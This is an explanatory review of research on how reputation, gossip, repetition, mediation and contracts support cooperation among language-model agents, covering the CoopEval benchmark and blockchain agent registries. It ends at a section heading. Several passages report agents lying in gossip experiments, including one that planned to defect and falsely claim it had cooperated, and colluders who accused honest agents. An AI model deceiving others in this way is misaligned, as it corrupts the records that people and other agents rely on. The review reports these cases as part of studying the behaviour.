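ALIGN uses free text. After each turn, the recipient chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a message of fewer than 150 words. The message goes into a permanent log that all agents can read. A donor bases its decision on this log and its own memory. The prompts describe every agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and contain no instruction to cooperate or follow a norm. In the main runs, they also include instructions for checking whether a strategy is an equilibrium.

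Zhu and colleagues ran the game with nine agents for 36 rounds, with a cost of 1, a benefit of 5 and γ = 0.99, far above the threshold of 0.2. The game ended once all 36 possible pairs had met, although the agents' prompts described it as continuing indefinitely. Each figure in the table is a cooperation rate over 180 decisions, from five runs per setting. In this game, the cooperation rate equals the welfare recovered.

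| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Signal 0 or 1, no agreed meaning | Signal 0 or 1, agreed meaning | Gossip plus donors' own reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
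| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| o4-mini | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| **Average** | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

Gossip raised cooperation in all eight models. The size of the effect is uncertain for some models because their runs varied widely. Qwen's 0.69, for example, has a standard error of 0.24. When Zhu and colleagues left out the explanation of equilibria, the average hardly changed, at 0.83, but the range widened to 0.46–1.00.

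Only some models cooperated for strategic reasons. When the prompts announced a last round, gossip could no longer make cooperation an equilibrium. DeepSeek Reasoner then never cooperated and o4-mini did so 2% of the time, while GPT-4o mini still cooperated 96% of the time. When Zhu and colleagues set γ to 0.1, below the threshold, DeepSeek Reasoner again never cooperated and GPT-4o mini cooperated 100% of the time. An agent that cooperates whatever the incentives adds to welfare in these runs, but it would be easy to exploit.

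The columns with signals show how cooperation changed when recipients could send only a 0 or a 1 instead of full messages. Without an agreed meaning for the signals, o4-mini's cooperation fell from 0.98 to 0.20. One o4-mini donor defected after reasoning that signals without a meaning could not enforce reciprocity. Once the prompts stated that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning, o4-mini returned to 0.99 and the average rose from 0.43 to 0.77. Zhu and colleagues emphasise that this is still below the average with full messages. But a convention that a platform could state in one sentence recovered most of the loss.

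### How gossip holds up against liars

Zhu and colleagues first added an agent that always defected and never posted anything. The others helped it less and less as reports about it accumulated. Reasoning models mostly criticised defectors, while chat models often described defections neutrally, which gives later donors less warning.

They then added two colluding agents that always defected, praised each other and accused honest agents of defecting. With most models, the honest agents still earned more on average than the colluders. The honest agents compared the messages with their own experience and discounted accusations that didn't fit. This test measures the gap in average earnings between the two groups, not how much welfare the false reports destroyed.

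Some lies came from ordinary agents. A Gemini recipient praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had defected. A Qwen recipient accused a donor that had helped it of defecting, and advised everyone else to withhold cooperation.

The last column of the table comes from a version in which donors could also report on themselves. The average fell from 0.86 to 0.58, and three of the eight models ended below 0.25, though Zhu and colleagues conclude that cooperation survives this for most models. Qwen fell from 0.69 to 0. In one first-round decision, it reasoned that no agent had a track record yet, so it could defect, claim to have cooperated and leave later donors with two conflicting reports. Llama 4 Maverick cooperated in 15% of its turns and reported truthfully in 15%, as would an agent that always claimed to have cooperated. DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini kept cooperating and reported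 truthfully at least 97% of the time. Gossip thus worked better when the only reporter was the agent with no stake in the donor's reputation.

A simulated market is closer to trading on a real platform. Six sellers choose between high and low quality, and six buyers choose between an expensive customised product, a cheap standard one and no purchase. Buyers can then publish reviews. If a high-quality customised sale counts as full cooperation and a low-quality standard sale as full defection, the reported payoffs give an average welfare recovered of 0.05 without reviews and 0.43 with them. With reviews, DeepSeek Reasoner reached 0.95 and GPT-4o mini stayed at 0. The average gain is about half that in the donation game, although agents had the same kind of public log in both.

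Zhu and colleagues report results separately for each model and describe no mixed population, so all agents in a run apparently used the same model. Such agents probably agree on how to interpret praise and criticism, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned human ideas about reputation in training. Agents built on different models might disagree about what counts as a justified refusal. The full log is practical only in small groups, so for larger ones Zhu and colleagues suggest retrieving only the messages about the current partner.

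In an earlier experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes avoided the problem of lying by showing donors what recipients had actually done. Populations of a single model played a donor game over several generations, and the most successful agents passed on their strategies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative than Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues object that the game had a known end, so cooperation was not an equilibrium, and that the outcome depended on favourable starting conditions. The experiment shows that one 2024 model could build on information about past conduct and that two others largely could not. It is weaker evidence that reputation makes cooperation worthwhile for self-interested agents.

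### Choosing partners by reputation

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) present RepuNet, a system in which agents use reputations to choose their partners. After each encounter, an agent describes its partner's reputation in words and scores it from −1 to 1. It then decides whether to keep the partner as a contact for later rounds. It may also gossip to another agent, which rates the gossip's credibility before revising its own opinion. Each agent keeps its own private database.

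Ren and colleagues ran each of three scenarios five times with 20 agents on GPT-4o mini. The table gives the cooperation rates in the last five rounds.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy-saving programme | Investment game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Without gossip | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Without reputations | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Without either | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

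In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates were similar with Qwen3 Plus (0.95 with RepuNet and 0.10 without) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.95 and 0.25). Mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5. An interaction with one defector therefore recovers three quarters of the possible welfare, so the cooperation rates probably understate welfare somewhat.

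Gossip contributed little because these agents could do almost as well from memory. In a population of 20, an agent soon has first-hand experience of many possible partners. Also, about 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scenario was positive, so it provided few warnings. The result may not hold on a platform with thousands of agents, where each agent has first-hand experience of few possible partners.

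Zhu and colleagues criticise RepuNet for relying on altruistic agents. RepuNet's prompts do describe ten of the 20 agents in the prisoner's dilemma as altruistic and cooperative, and the other ten as rational and self-interested. But altruism can't explain the whole effect, because cooperation fell to 0.09 without RepuNet. If the altruists always cooperated and all agents traded equally often, the other ten must have cooperated about 86% of the time to produce the rate of 0.93 with RepuNet. However, the agents cut off partners with bad reputations, so defectors may have traded less and counted for less in the average.

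The altruists still help cooperation begin, because they give the other agents good partners to choose from the first round, and a self-interested agent gains by joining them. The prompts also instruct agents to judge one another on trustworthiness, willingness to help and competence, so the population didn't have to develop its own standard of good conduct. RepuNet's results therefore apply to a platform that already has many cooperative agents and a common standard. They don't show that choosing partners would produce cooperation in a population where every agent starts out self-interested.

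### Registries in use

Reputation records for AI agents already exist outside the laboratory. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering agents on public blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. According to *AgentValve* (2026), its contracts have been running on Ethereum since January 2026. An identity registry lists the agents, a reputation registry collects clients' feedback, and a validation registry is meant for independent checks of the work. The standard, published on the Ethereum Improvement Proposals site, leaves most of the scoring to outside services.

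*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that each identity is a token that its owner can transfer. An operator could therefore sell a good record along with the name. A developer in the forum thread *ERC-8004* pointed out that the model behind an agent isn't part of its registered identity. If the operator replaces the model, the new one inherits a reputation it didn't earn. An agent's record can also be split across blockchains. The forum post *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* describes its author's agent, which has a separate identity and score on each of three blockchains. An agent with a bad score on one chain could thus present a clean one on another.

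The feedback is sparse and hard to verify. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) contains 980 feedback records from 197 client addresses. No client had withdrawn any feedback, and hardly anyone had used the validation registry. In later figures from *AgentValve*, more than 98% of the feedback on each of three chains (Ethereum, BNB Chain and Base) had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task, so a reader can't tell whether any trade took place.

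Many of the reviewers may not be independent either. One operator can open many accounts and pose as a crowd of satisfied clients, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. The analysis that *AgentValve* cites traced reviewers' accounts to whoever first funded them and flagged groups of accounts that shared a funder.

| | Ethereum | BNB Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
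| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A common source of money doesn't prove coordination, so these are only suspected fakes. But lying successfully takes very little effort. If clients trust agents that score at least 90, one top rating would lift the median rated agent over that threshold on all three chains.

Requiring proof of payment would help less than it seems, because an operator that pays its own second account loses only the transaction fee. As another safeguard, the standard requires anyone who requests a summary score to specify whose reviews should count, according to the documentation of a software library, Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*. This keeps out unknown accounts, but the requester must already know which reviewers to trust.

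*AgentValve* proposes to limit how much trust can flow from honest agents to a group of accounts. Suppose honest agents have extended a total of 5 units of trust to an operator's accounts. The operator can add a thousand more accounts that vouch for one another without limit, but the group still receives no more than 5 units from outside. Fake accounts gain nothing by praising each other, although an operator can still earn real trust first and cheat afterwards.

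## What theory and human experiments say about the order

The most general theorem on these mechanisms doesn't show that either repetition or reputation recovers more welfare, even though more can go wrong with reputation. Agents can lie in their reports, disagree about who is good or come back under a new name. Models produce a ranking only when they include errors and how often the same two agents meet.

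### One theorem for four mechanisms

Theorem 1 in the CoopEval paper by Tewolde and colleagues applies to one-shot games in which some combination of actions is better for every player than a Nash equilibrium. With repetition, Reputation+, mediation or contracting, the players can get the payoffs of that combination in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Repetition and Reputation+ also require a high enough continuation probability δ.

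The proof for **repetition** extends grim trigger to any such game, with the one-shot equilibrium as the permanent punishment. Let M be the most an agent can gain in one round by departing from the preferred combination, and D the amount it then loses in each later round. Departing doesn't pay if

M ≤ δD / (1 − δ)

The right-hand side grows without limit as δ approaches 1, so some δ below 1 is always high enough.

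Under **Reputation+**, partners change every round, so the proof labels each agent good or bad, and all agents start as good. An agent becomes permanently bad if it departs from the preferred combination while all its partners are good. Agents play the preferred combination if all their partners are good and the one-shot equilibrium if any partner is bad. This is a harsh version of the standing rule because a cheat gets only the one-shot payoff from then on.

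Taken literally, this strategy has a bad agent cooperate with a good partner that is about to defect on it. The bad agent would do better to defect, so the strategy should also depend on the agent's own label.

Even with this correction, reputation can need a higher δ than repetition. Suppose only two of ten agents are still good. They meet in one round out of nine on average, so they have little future cooperation to lose. In the prisoner's dilemma, δ must be at least 0.9 to stop them from cheating each other, compared with 0.5 under repetition. This situation may never arise, but in a subgame perfect equilibrium the agents' strategies must be optimal there too.

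The other two proofs are shorter. A mediator can cooperate on everyone's behalf if all players delegate to it, and otherwise defect on behalf of those who delegated. A contract can require every player to pay 2 points to a partner that cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating then yields 2 points and defecting yields 1, whatever the partner does.

Reputation− has a weaker guarantee because agents can't see enough to work out the labels. An agent can see that its partner once defected, but not whether the partner did so against a known cheat. Tewolde and colleagues therefore use a cruder strategy, in which agents defect whenever a visible record contains anything other than full cooperation. This deters cheating but also punishes the victims, whose records show the same interaction. Tewolde and colleagues claim only that the strategy is a Nash equilibrium, which doesn't require the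 threat to defect to be credible.

The same limit applies to Reputation+ when agents see only recent rounds, because the labels depend on the full history of play. The models in CoopEval saw three rounds, so the version of Reputation+ they played has no stronger guarantee than Reputation−.

### Why the theorem gives no ranking

Universal defection also remains a subgame perfect equilibrium under all four mechanisms. Zhu and colleagues make the same point about gossip, which can't help if all donors ignore it.

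Many other equilibria lie between the two extremes. Suppose agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma all expect each other to defect for three rounds and then play grim trigger. With δ at 0.8, no agent gains by departing from this plan, and welfare recovered is 0.8³, or 0.51. If they defect for ten rounds first, welfare recovered falls to 0.11. Agents can reach any score in between if they use a public coin toss to choose between two starting rounds for cooperation. The same delays are possible under Reputation+ when δ is high enough.

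For both repetition and reputation, theory therefore allows any score from 0 to 1. The theorem shows that each mechanism can work, but what agents earn depends on what they expect of one another. According to Tewolde and colleagues, certain forms of contracting narrow the range of scores by ruling out equilibria with low welfare, although they may divide the gains unequally.

### When each form of reciprocity can work

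*A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) puts both forms of reciprocity into one model. The model repeatedly picks two agents at random from a population of *n* to play a donation game, in which each can give the other a benefit *b* at a cost *c* to itself. Agents that use indirect reciprocity consider how a partner treated others as well as how it treated them, but they misread each of the partner's interactions with others with probability ε. The probability that the same two agents will meet again is δ.

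Direct and indirect reciprocity each have essentially one simple strategy that sustains full cooperation in equilibrium. For direct reciprocity it is generous tit-for-tat, which forgives some defections. For indirect reciprocity it is what Schmid and colleagues call generous scoring, which responds to a partner's last observed action towards anyone and also forgives some defections. Ordinary image scoring fails because a donor that refuses to help a defector damages its own reputation. Generous scoring forgives just often enough that the donor loses as much from this damage as it saves by refusing. The donor then does equally well whether it follows the strategy or departs from it.

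The two strategies work under different conditions:

- direct reciprocity: δ ≥ *c* / *b*
- indirect reciprocity: δ ≥ *c* / (*b* + (*n* − 2)((1 − 2ε)*b* − *c*))

With 50 agents, a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, direct reciprocity needs δ to be at least 0.5. Indirect reciprocity needs a δ of only 0.025 if agents misread 5% of the interactions they are not part of, but it cannot work at any δ if they misread 30%.

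| Chance of meeting again (δ) | Outside interactions misread (ε) | Direct reciprocity can work | Indirect reciprocity can work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | No | Yes |
| 0.8 | 30% | Yes | No |
| 0.8 | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| 0.2 | 30% | No | No |

Indirect reciprocity does better than direct reciprocity when partners rarely meet again and information is good, and worse when partners meet often and information is bad. With these payoffs, the two thresholds are equal when agents misread exactly a quarter of outside interactions.

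Even when direct and indirect reciprocity can both work, they may recover different amounts of welfare. In the third row, direct reciprocity recovers all the welfare because the model assumes that agents never misread their own trades. Under generous scoring, agents forgive about 44% of defections, but misreadings still cause some unjustified refusals. In the long run, the share of partners an agent considers good, *h*, satisfies *h* = 0.443 + 0.557 × (0.05 + 0.9*h*), which gives 0.94. Agents help 94% of the time, so welfare recovered is 0.94.

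Direct reciprocity has this advantage only if first-hand experience is more accurate than information about others. When Schmid and colleagues applied the same error rate to both, indirect reciprocity could work wherever direct reciprocity could. On a platform, whether first-hand experience is more accurate depends on the service. A client may notice that a dataset it received is corrupted, while others have to rely on its report. But if the client can't judge a translation any better than an outsider can, its own experience is no more accurate than theirs.

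Population size matters too. For δ to reach 0.5, an agent must meet a given partner once more on average. If a platform pairs agents at random, that takes 49 further trades per agent with 50 agents and 999 with 1,000. At a 5% error rate, the threshold for indirect reciprocity is about 1.25 further trades with anybody, for either population size. To use direct reciprocity, a large platform therefore has to keep pairing the same agents.

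These thresholds apply to the donation game. *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas* (Hübner, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to other games.

### What a few defectors cost

An equilibrium describes a population where everyone already follows the strategy, but Schmid and colleagues also calculate payoffs in a large population where some agents cooperate conditionally and the rest always defect. The table uses their formulas with a benefit of 2, a cost of 1 and δ = 0.8, for cooperators that forgive 10% of defections and never misread anything.

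| Conditional cooperators | Form of reciprocity | Payoff to a cooperator | Payoff to a defector | Welfare recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Direct | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 90% | Indirect | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 50% | Direct | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 50% | Indirect | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Defectors earn less under indirect reciprocity than under direct reciprocity, because agents refuse to help them without first being cheated. But cooperators also lose a lot, because onlookers who judge only the action may refuse to help a cooperator that has refused to help a defector. Under direct reciprocity, a refusal affects only how the two agents involved treat each other.

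Part of the gap between the two forms comes from this way of judging. Simple standing would narrow the gap if observers agreed on who the defectors were.

Schmid and colleagues also simulated populations in which agents copy successful strategies. Indirect reciprocity led to more cooperation when agents interacted only a few times, but direct reciprocity did better with very many interactions, even without errors. Frequent random changes of strategy, which keep bringing in new defectors, barely affected cooperation under direct reciprocity but sharply reduced it under indirect reciprocity. A population that many developers keep adding agents to may resemble this last case.

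### People trading with strangers and with partners

Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, compared the two forms directly, with human traders. A buyer and a seller each start with 35 points. The buyer can spend all 35 on an item they value at 50. The seller then either ships the item, at a cost of 20, or keeps the money without shipping. If the seller ships, both end with 50 points. If not, the seller ends with 70 and the buyer with 0.

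The total is 100 points after an honest trade and 70 after a fraud or no trade. Welfare recovered is therefore the share of possible trades that people complete honestly.

The experiment had 144 participants, mostly undergraduates, who traded for 30 rounds and kept their earnings in cash. Each played in one of three markets:

- In the **strangers market**, buyers never met the same seller twice and knew nothing about the seller's past.
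- In the **feedback market**, buyers also met a new seller each time, but saw everything that seller had done with earlier orders.
- In the **partners market**, the same two people traded in every round and took turns as buyer and seller.

| Market | Buyers who placed an order | Buyers who trusted an untested seller | Welfare recovered, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 37% | 65% | 0.13 |
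| Feedback | 56% | 77% | 0.4 |
| Partners | 83% | 93% | 0.7 |

The last column combines three results. Sellers in the strangers market shipped about 36% of their orders. The feedback market completed 2.8 times as many trades as the strangers market, and the partners market completed 1.8 times as many as the feedback market.

Standard theory predicted no gap between the feedback and partners markets, because sellers have the same reason to be honest whether the next buyer is the same person or someone who can read their record. If everyone cared only about money, nobody should have traded in any of the markets, because all participants knew round 30 was the last. If buyers suspect that a few sellers are honest by nature, the other sellers gain by imitating them until near the end, and this applies equally in both markets. Trade collapsed in the last two rounds in both markets, which suggests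 that many sellers had been honest for strategic reasons.

Lies and disagreements cannot explain the gap either, because the computer recorded every shipment truthfully. Bolton and colleagues instead point to benefits that traders in the feedback market create for others. A buyer who tries an untested seller produces information that mostly helps later buyers. On average, such buyers ended with 31 points, less than the 35 they could have kept by not buying. Those who bought from a seller who had shipped the last order ended with 40, so it was better to let somebody else test a seller first. In the partners market, buyers used the information themselves, and trying an untested partner left them with 40 points on average.

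Honest sellers in the feedback market also helped their competitors, because buyers they treated well became more willing to trust other sellers. When a seller had shipped its previous order, buyers bought from it about 67% of the time if the last seller they had dealt with was honest, and 58% if that last seller had cheated them. An honest seller therefore got only part of the benefit of shipping, whereas in the partners market the whole benefit stayed within the pair.

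The evidence comes from only three sessions per market, although the differences in completed trades between all three markets were statistically significant. Prices were fixed, and buyers could only accept or decline the seller they were given. If buyers could choose among competing sellers, a seller with a bad record would lose more business, which might narrow the gap. Feedback was also automatic and complete. On real platforms, many buyers leave no feedback, which would make reputation less effective.

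### Other comparisons with people

In *Personal experience and reputation interact in human decisions to help reciprocally* (Molleman, van den Broek and Egas, 2013), people had both their own experience of someone and that person's reputation to go on. When the two conflicted, most decisions followed personal experience. Similarly, in the market experiment, people's own dealings influenced them even when they could see a complete record of the other person.

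Two other experiments concern parts of a reputation system, but neither can show whether reputation recovers more welfare than repetition. Milinski and colleagues (2001) compared simple with higher-order judgement, and Tewolde and colleagues cite their work as evidence that simple rules describe human behaviour better. People seem to judge others mainly by whether they helped, and less by whom they helped. If so, the extra context in Reputation+ may be of little use to people, although the theorem depends on it. Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016) compared gossip with punishment, and Zhu and colleagues cite that study among others showing that gossip can support cooperation in human groups.

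One human result seems to reverse the order. Tewolde and colleagues call *Direct versus Indirect Reciprocity*, an experiment by Dufwenberg, Gneezy and colleagues (2001), the closest earlier comparison to their own, and report that people tended to give more under indirect than under direct reciprocity. The experiment builds on a trust game in which one player sends money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to give back. The receiver rewards the sender under direct reciprocity and someone else under indirect reciprocity. According to the working-paper version, *An Experimental Test of Direct and Indirect Reciprocity*, some receivers also weren't certain how much the money had been multiplied.

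Dufwenberg and colleagues' experiment tests upstream reciprocity, in which people respond to how they were treated by helping or not helping someone else, whereas a reputation mechanism rewards people for how they treated others. *Measuring Indirect Reciprocity* lists the experiment among those that offer no strategic incentive to be generous, and describes the results of such studies as generally inconclusive. *Experimental comparison of direct, general, and indirect reciprocity* (Herne, Lappalainen and Kestilä-Kekkonen, 2013) found that people reciprocated as strongly towards someone else as towards the person who had treated them well or badly. An agent that only maximises its own points would give nothing back in either version of Dufwenberg and colleagues' game, so the game's result is weak evidence of how such an agent would respond to a reputation system.

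## The measured ranking for language-model agents

In theory, repetition and reputation can each recover anywhere from none to all of the welfare, so ranking them requires measurement. Tewolde and colleagues carried out the first such comparison on language-model agents. Their benchmark, CoopEval, runs the same models on the same games and changes only the mechanism. Contracting recovered the most welfare, followed by mediation and then repetition. Both versions of reputation recovered far less.

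### How CoopEval runs a game

CoopEval tests six players, all built on models from late 2025 or earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 ran with low reasoning. Two players used Gemini 3 Flash, one with medium reasoning and one with none. The other two were the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which was the cheapest to run. Every player except Gemini without reasoning wrote out its thinking before deciding.

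The prompts instruct each model to maximise its own total points. They give the payoffs but not the name of the game, and they label the actions A0 and A1 instead of cooperation and defection. A model answers with a percentage for each action, and the program draws the action at random using those percentages. Tewolde and colleagues chose this format because language models are poor at acting randomly. Other agents later see only the action drawn, so a model that puts 90% on cooperating looks like a defector one time in ten, which has the same effect as an accidental defection.

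Each of the 36 possible ordered pairs in a two-player game, and each of the 216 possible ordered trios in the public goods game, plays three times. Reputation depends on agents changing partners, so in the reputation games the program rematches them at random every round. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

Under repetition and reputation, the prompts give an 80% chance of another round and show the last three rounds. The program plays 15 rounds. Random rematching can pair the same two agents again, so the reputation tests leave some room for direct reciprocity as well. In a sample prompt from Tewolde and colleagues, an agent faces "Agent #10" twice in a row.

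In the same prompt, Reputation+ adds extra information under each past match by listing the partner's earlier matches, and under those the earlier matches of that partner's partners. A three-round history of two agents takes up 14 lines this way but describes only six different matches, because many lines repeat each other. Without the nested entries, six lines would cover five of those matches. In a three-player game, the history would need 39 lines with the nested entries and nine without them.

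### How agents choose a mediator or a contract

Mediation and contracting work even though the agents play the game only once. But in CoopEval, the agents must first design the mediator or the contract themselves.

Under **mediation**, each agent proposes a mediator by specifying what action the mediator will take for those who delegate to it, depending on how many do. The agents then approve or reject each proposal. The proposal with the most approvals wins, and the program breaks ties at random. Each agent can then delegate its move to the winning mediator or choose its own action.

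A good mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if both agents delegate to it and defects if only one does. The table shows one agent's payoffs with this mediator.

| | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Agent cooperates** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than either alternative, and it is better than both when the partner also delegates. A mediator that cooperated even when only one player delegated would be useless, because the other player could defect and collect 3 points.

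For **contracting**, each agent proposes a number of points for every action. Whoever takes the action receives that many points from the others, or gives them that many if the number is negative. After the same kind of vote, each agent decides whether to sign the winning contract, which takes effect only if everyone signs.

The models were good at designing mediators and contracts. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89% of the mediators they proposed made joint delegation a Nash equilibrium. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two dilemmas. In the public goods game, 94% of the contracts made contributing at least weakly dominant, meaning never worse than withholding and sometimes better.

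The models had more trouble proposing contracts for the trust game. Claude's proposals succeeded 83% of the time, and those of the other models only 50 to 67%. The size of the payment may be one reason. In the prisoner's dilemma, the reward for cooperating and the penalty for defecting have to add up to only 1 point to remove the temptation to defect. In the trust game, an owner gains 10 points by keeping everything, so the reward and penalty have to add up to 10.

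A group can do well if only one member proposes a good design. If each of two agents independently has an 80% chance of proposing a good mediator, at least one does so 96% of the time, and the agents can then vote for it. In most combinations of mechanism and game, all agents approved at least one proposal in 70 to 90% of cases. They signed the winning contracts unanimously even more often. With mediators, GPT-4o and Qwen frequently failed to delegate after the vote, which Tewolde and colleagues give as the reason contracting did better than mediation.

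### The overall ranking

The next table shows the welfare recovered across the four dilemmas when all six models are equally common. It also shows the highest and lowest model scores under each mechanism.

| Mechanism | Average | Best-paid model | Worst-paid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.143 | −0.132 |
| Reputation+ | 0.227 | 0.315 | 0.089 |
| Reputation− | 0.321 | 0.399 | 0.200 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.650 | 0.496 |
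| Mediation | 0.695 | 0.868 | 0.243 |
| Contracting | 0.801 | 1.138 | 0.450 |

Most of the cooperation without a mechanism came from GPT-4o. It cooperated about half the time, but only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game, while the newer models nearly always defected. As a result, it scored −0.132, less than it would have earned if everyone had defected. In some cases its reasoning identified one action as dominant, but it randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable".

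Repetition recovered almost twice as much welfare as Reputation− and more than two and a half times as much as Reputation+. It also spread the gains most evenly of the three leading mechanisms. Its lowest-scoring model, GPT-4o, scored 0.496, above the lowest score under contracting and about double the lowest under mediation. Repetition would come first if the ranking used the lowest-scoring model instead of the average.

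### The ranking game by game

The average over the four games hides large differences between them. The table below shows the welfare recovered in each dilemma, based on Tewolde and colleagues' payoffs. The last row, the stag hunt, is in points because it is a coordination problem and isn't included in the average. Its highest result, 5 points, is apparently the payoff when both hunters catch a stag together.

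| Game | None | Reputation+ | Reputation− | Repetition | Mediation | Contracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Stag hunt (points) | 3.67 | 4.89 | 4.96 | 4.79 | 4.71 | 4.33 |

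Repetition beat both versions of reputation in every dilemma. The order at the top is less consistent across dilemmas. Nearly all of contracting's lead over mediation comes from the public goods game. Over the other three dilemmas, contracting averages 0.78 and mediation 0.77.

Reputation did not help in the traveler's dilemma, where both versions scored slightly below the unmodified game, but Reputation− recovered two thirds of the welfare in the trust game. A platform whose agents mostly face trust problems would therefore lose much less welfare by relying on records than the averages suggest.

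The trust game also produced repetition's best score, 0.89, ahead of mediation and contracting. This is surprising because cooperation in that game requires a continuation probability of at least 0.625, the highest threshold of the four dilemmas. Repetition scored 0.36 in the traveler's dilemma, where the threshold is only 0.25. The continuation probability δ was 0.8 in every game, so the margin above the threshold evidently predicted the models' scores poorly.

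The structure of the two games explains part of this difference. Welfare in the trust game depends only on whether the investor invests, so a score of 0.89 means that investors did so in 89% of rounds, with early rounds weighted more heavily. An investor that gets nothing back has reason to stop, so continued investment suggests that most owners shared.

In the traveler's dilemma, the two sellers recover no welfare in a round if either names the low price. If each seller independently names 5 in 60% of the rounds and 2 in the rest, both name 5 in only 36% of the rounds, so they recover 0.36 of the welfare. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that cooperate 60% of the time recover 0.60.

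The public goods game adds a third player. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of both this game and the traveler's dilemma, even under repetition. These three models are absent from a quarter of all pairs but only an eighth of all trios. Most trios therefore started with at least one likely free-rider, and the other players could not punish it without also hurting anyone still contributing.

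In the stag hunt, the order is almost reversed. The two versions of reputation ranked highest, and contracting ranked last among the mechanisms. Agents only need assurance that the other player will hunt the stag, and a record of past hunts can provide it. A contract adds terms to negotiate, even though agents who have that assurance have no temptation to defect. GPT-4o and Qwen each averaged about 5 points under Reputation− but only 3.5 under contracting. Tewolde and colleagues take this as a warning that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models.

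### Why reputation lagged behind repetition

Under reputation, cooperation failed in many games in the first round, before any agent had a record. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, all models except the two Gemini settings free-rode or undercut their partners at rates between 50 and 100%. The same models were only slightly hesitant in the trust game. The visible history in the two harder games therefore began with defections, and agents that might have cooperated with a good partner had few to choose from.

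A good record also brought surprisingly little reward. The models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history. They defected 80 to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected, so an agent still had something to lose by defecting.

The models' written reasoning gives some indication of what they were considering. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check each piece of reasoning for 15 possible justifications. Uncertainty about what other players intended appeared in 58% of the reasoning under reputation, far more than under any other mechanism. Reciprocity appeared occasionally under repetition, mostly with Claude and the reasoning version of Gemini, but not under reputation. The models gave little thought to social norms under any mechanism.

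Indirect reciprocity depends on a shared rule for judging conduct, but CoopEval's agents see raw histories and have no opportunity to agree on such a rule. Tewolde names this as one possible reason for the low scores. A reputation mechanism could define good conduct for the agents, but the benchmark doesn't yet include one that does.

The analysis is limited evidence of what caused the models' decisions, because GPT-5.2 judged its own reasoning as well as that of the other models, and the reasoning a model writes before a decision may not be what produced it. However, the low rate of reciprocity under reputation matches the models' behaviour towards past cooperators.

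Defectors also do more damage when partners change. Suppose one agent in six always defects and the others refuse to cooperate with it. Over three rounds with random partners, 42% of the cooperative agents meet the defector at least once, so their visible records contain a defection. In the public goods game, with two partners per round, the share is 67%. An observer who sees only the action cannot tell these agents apart from the defector.

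Reputation+ scored lower than Reputation− in all four dilemmas, even though it should solve this problem by showing whom an agent was facing when it defected. The gap was largest in the trust game, at 0.43 against 0.67. Tewolde suggests that the extra information became clutter. With Reputation+, an agent has to work through a nested history, infer what it predicts and decide how to respond, whereas a contract states the new incentives outright and a mediator leaves only the choice of whether to delegate.

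Clutter can't be the whole explanation, because the same nested histories did no harm in the stag hunt, where Reputation+ reached 4.89 of 5 points. Those histories were easier to read, though, because nearly everyone hunted the stag and so the entries agreed with each other. The format seems to cause trouble mainly when the record is mixed and the agent has to decide who was at fault.

### Shorter histories and shorter games

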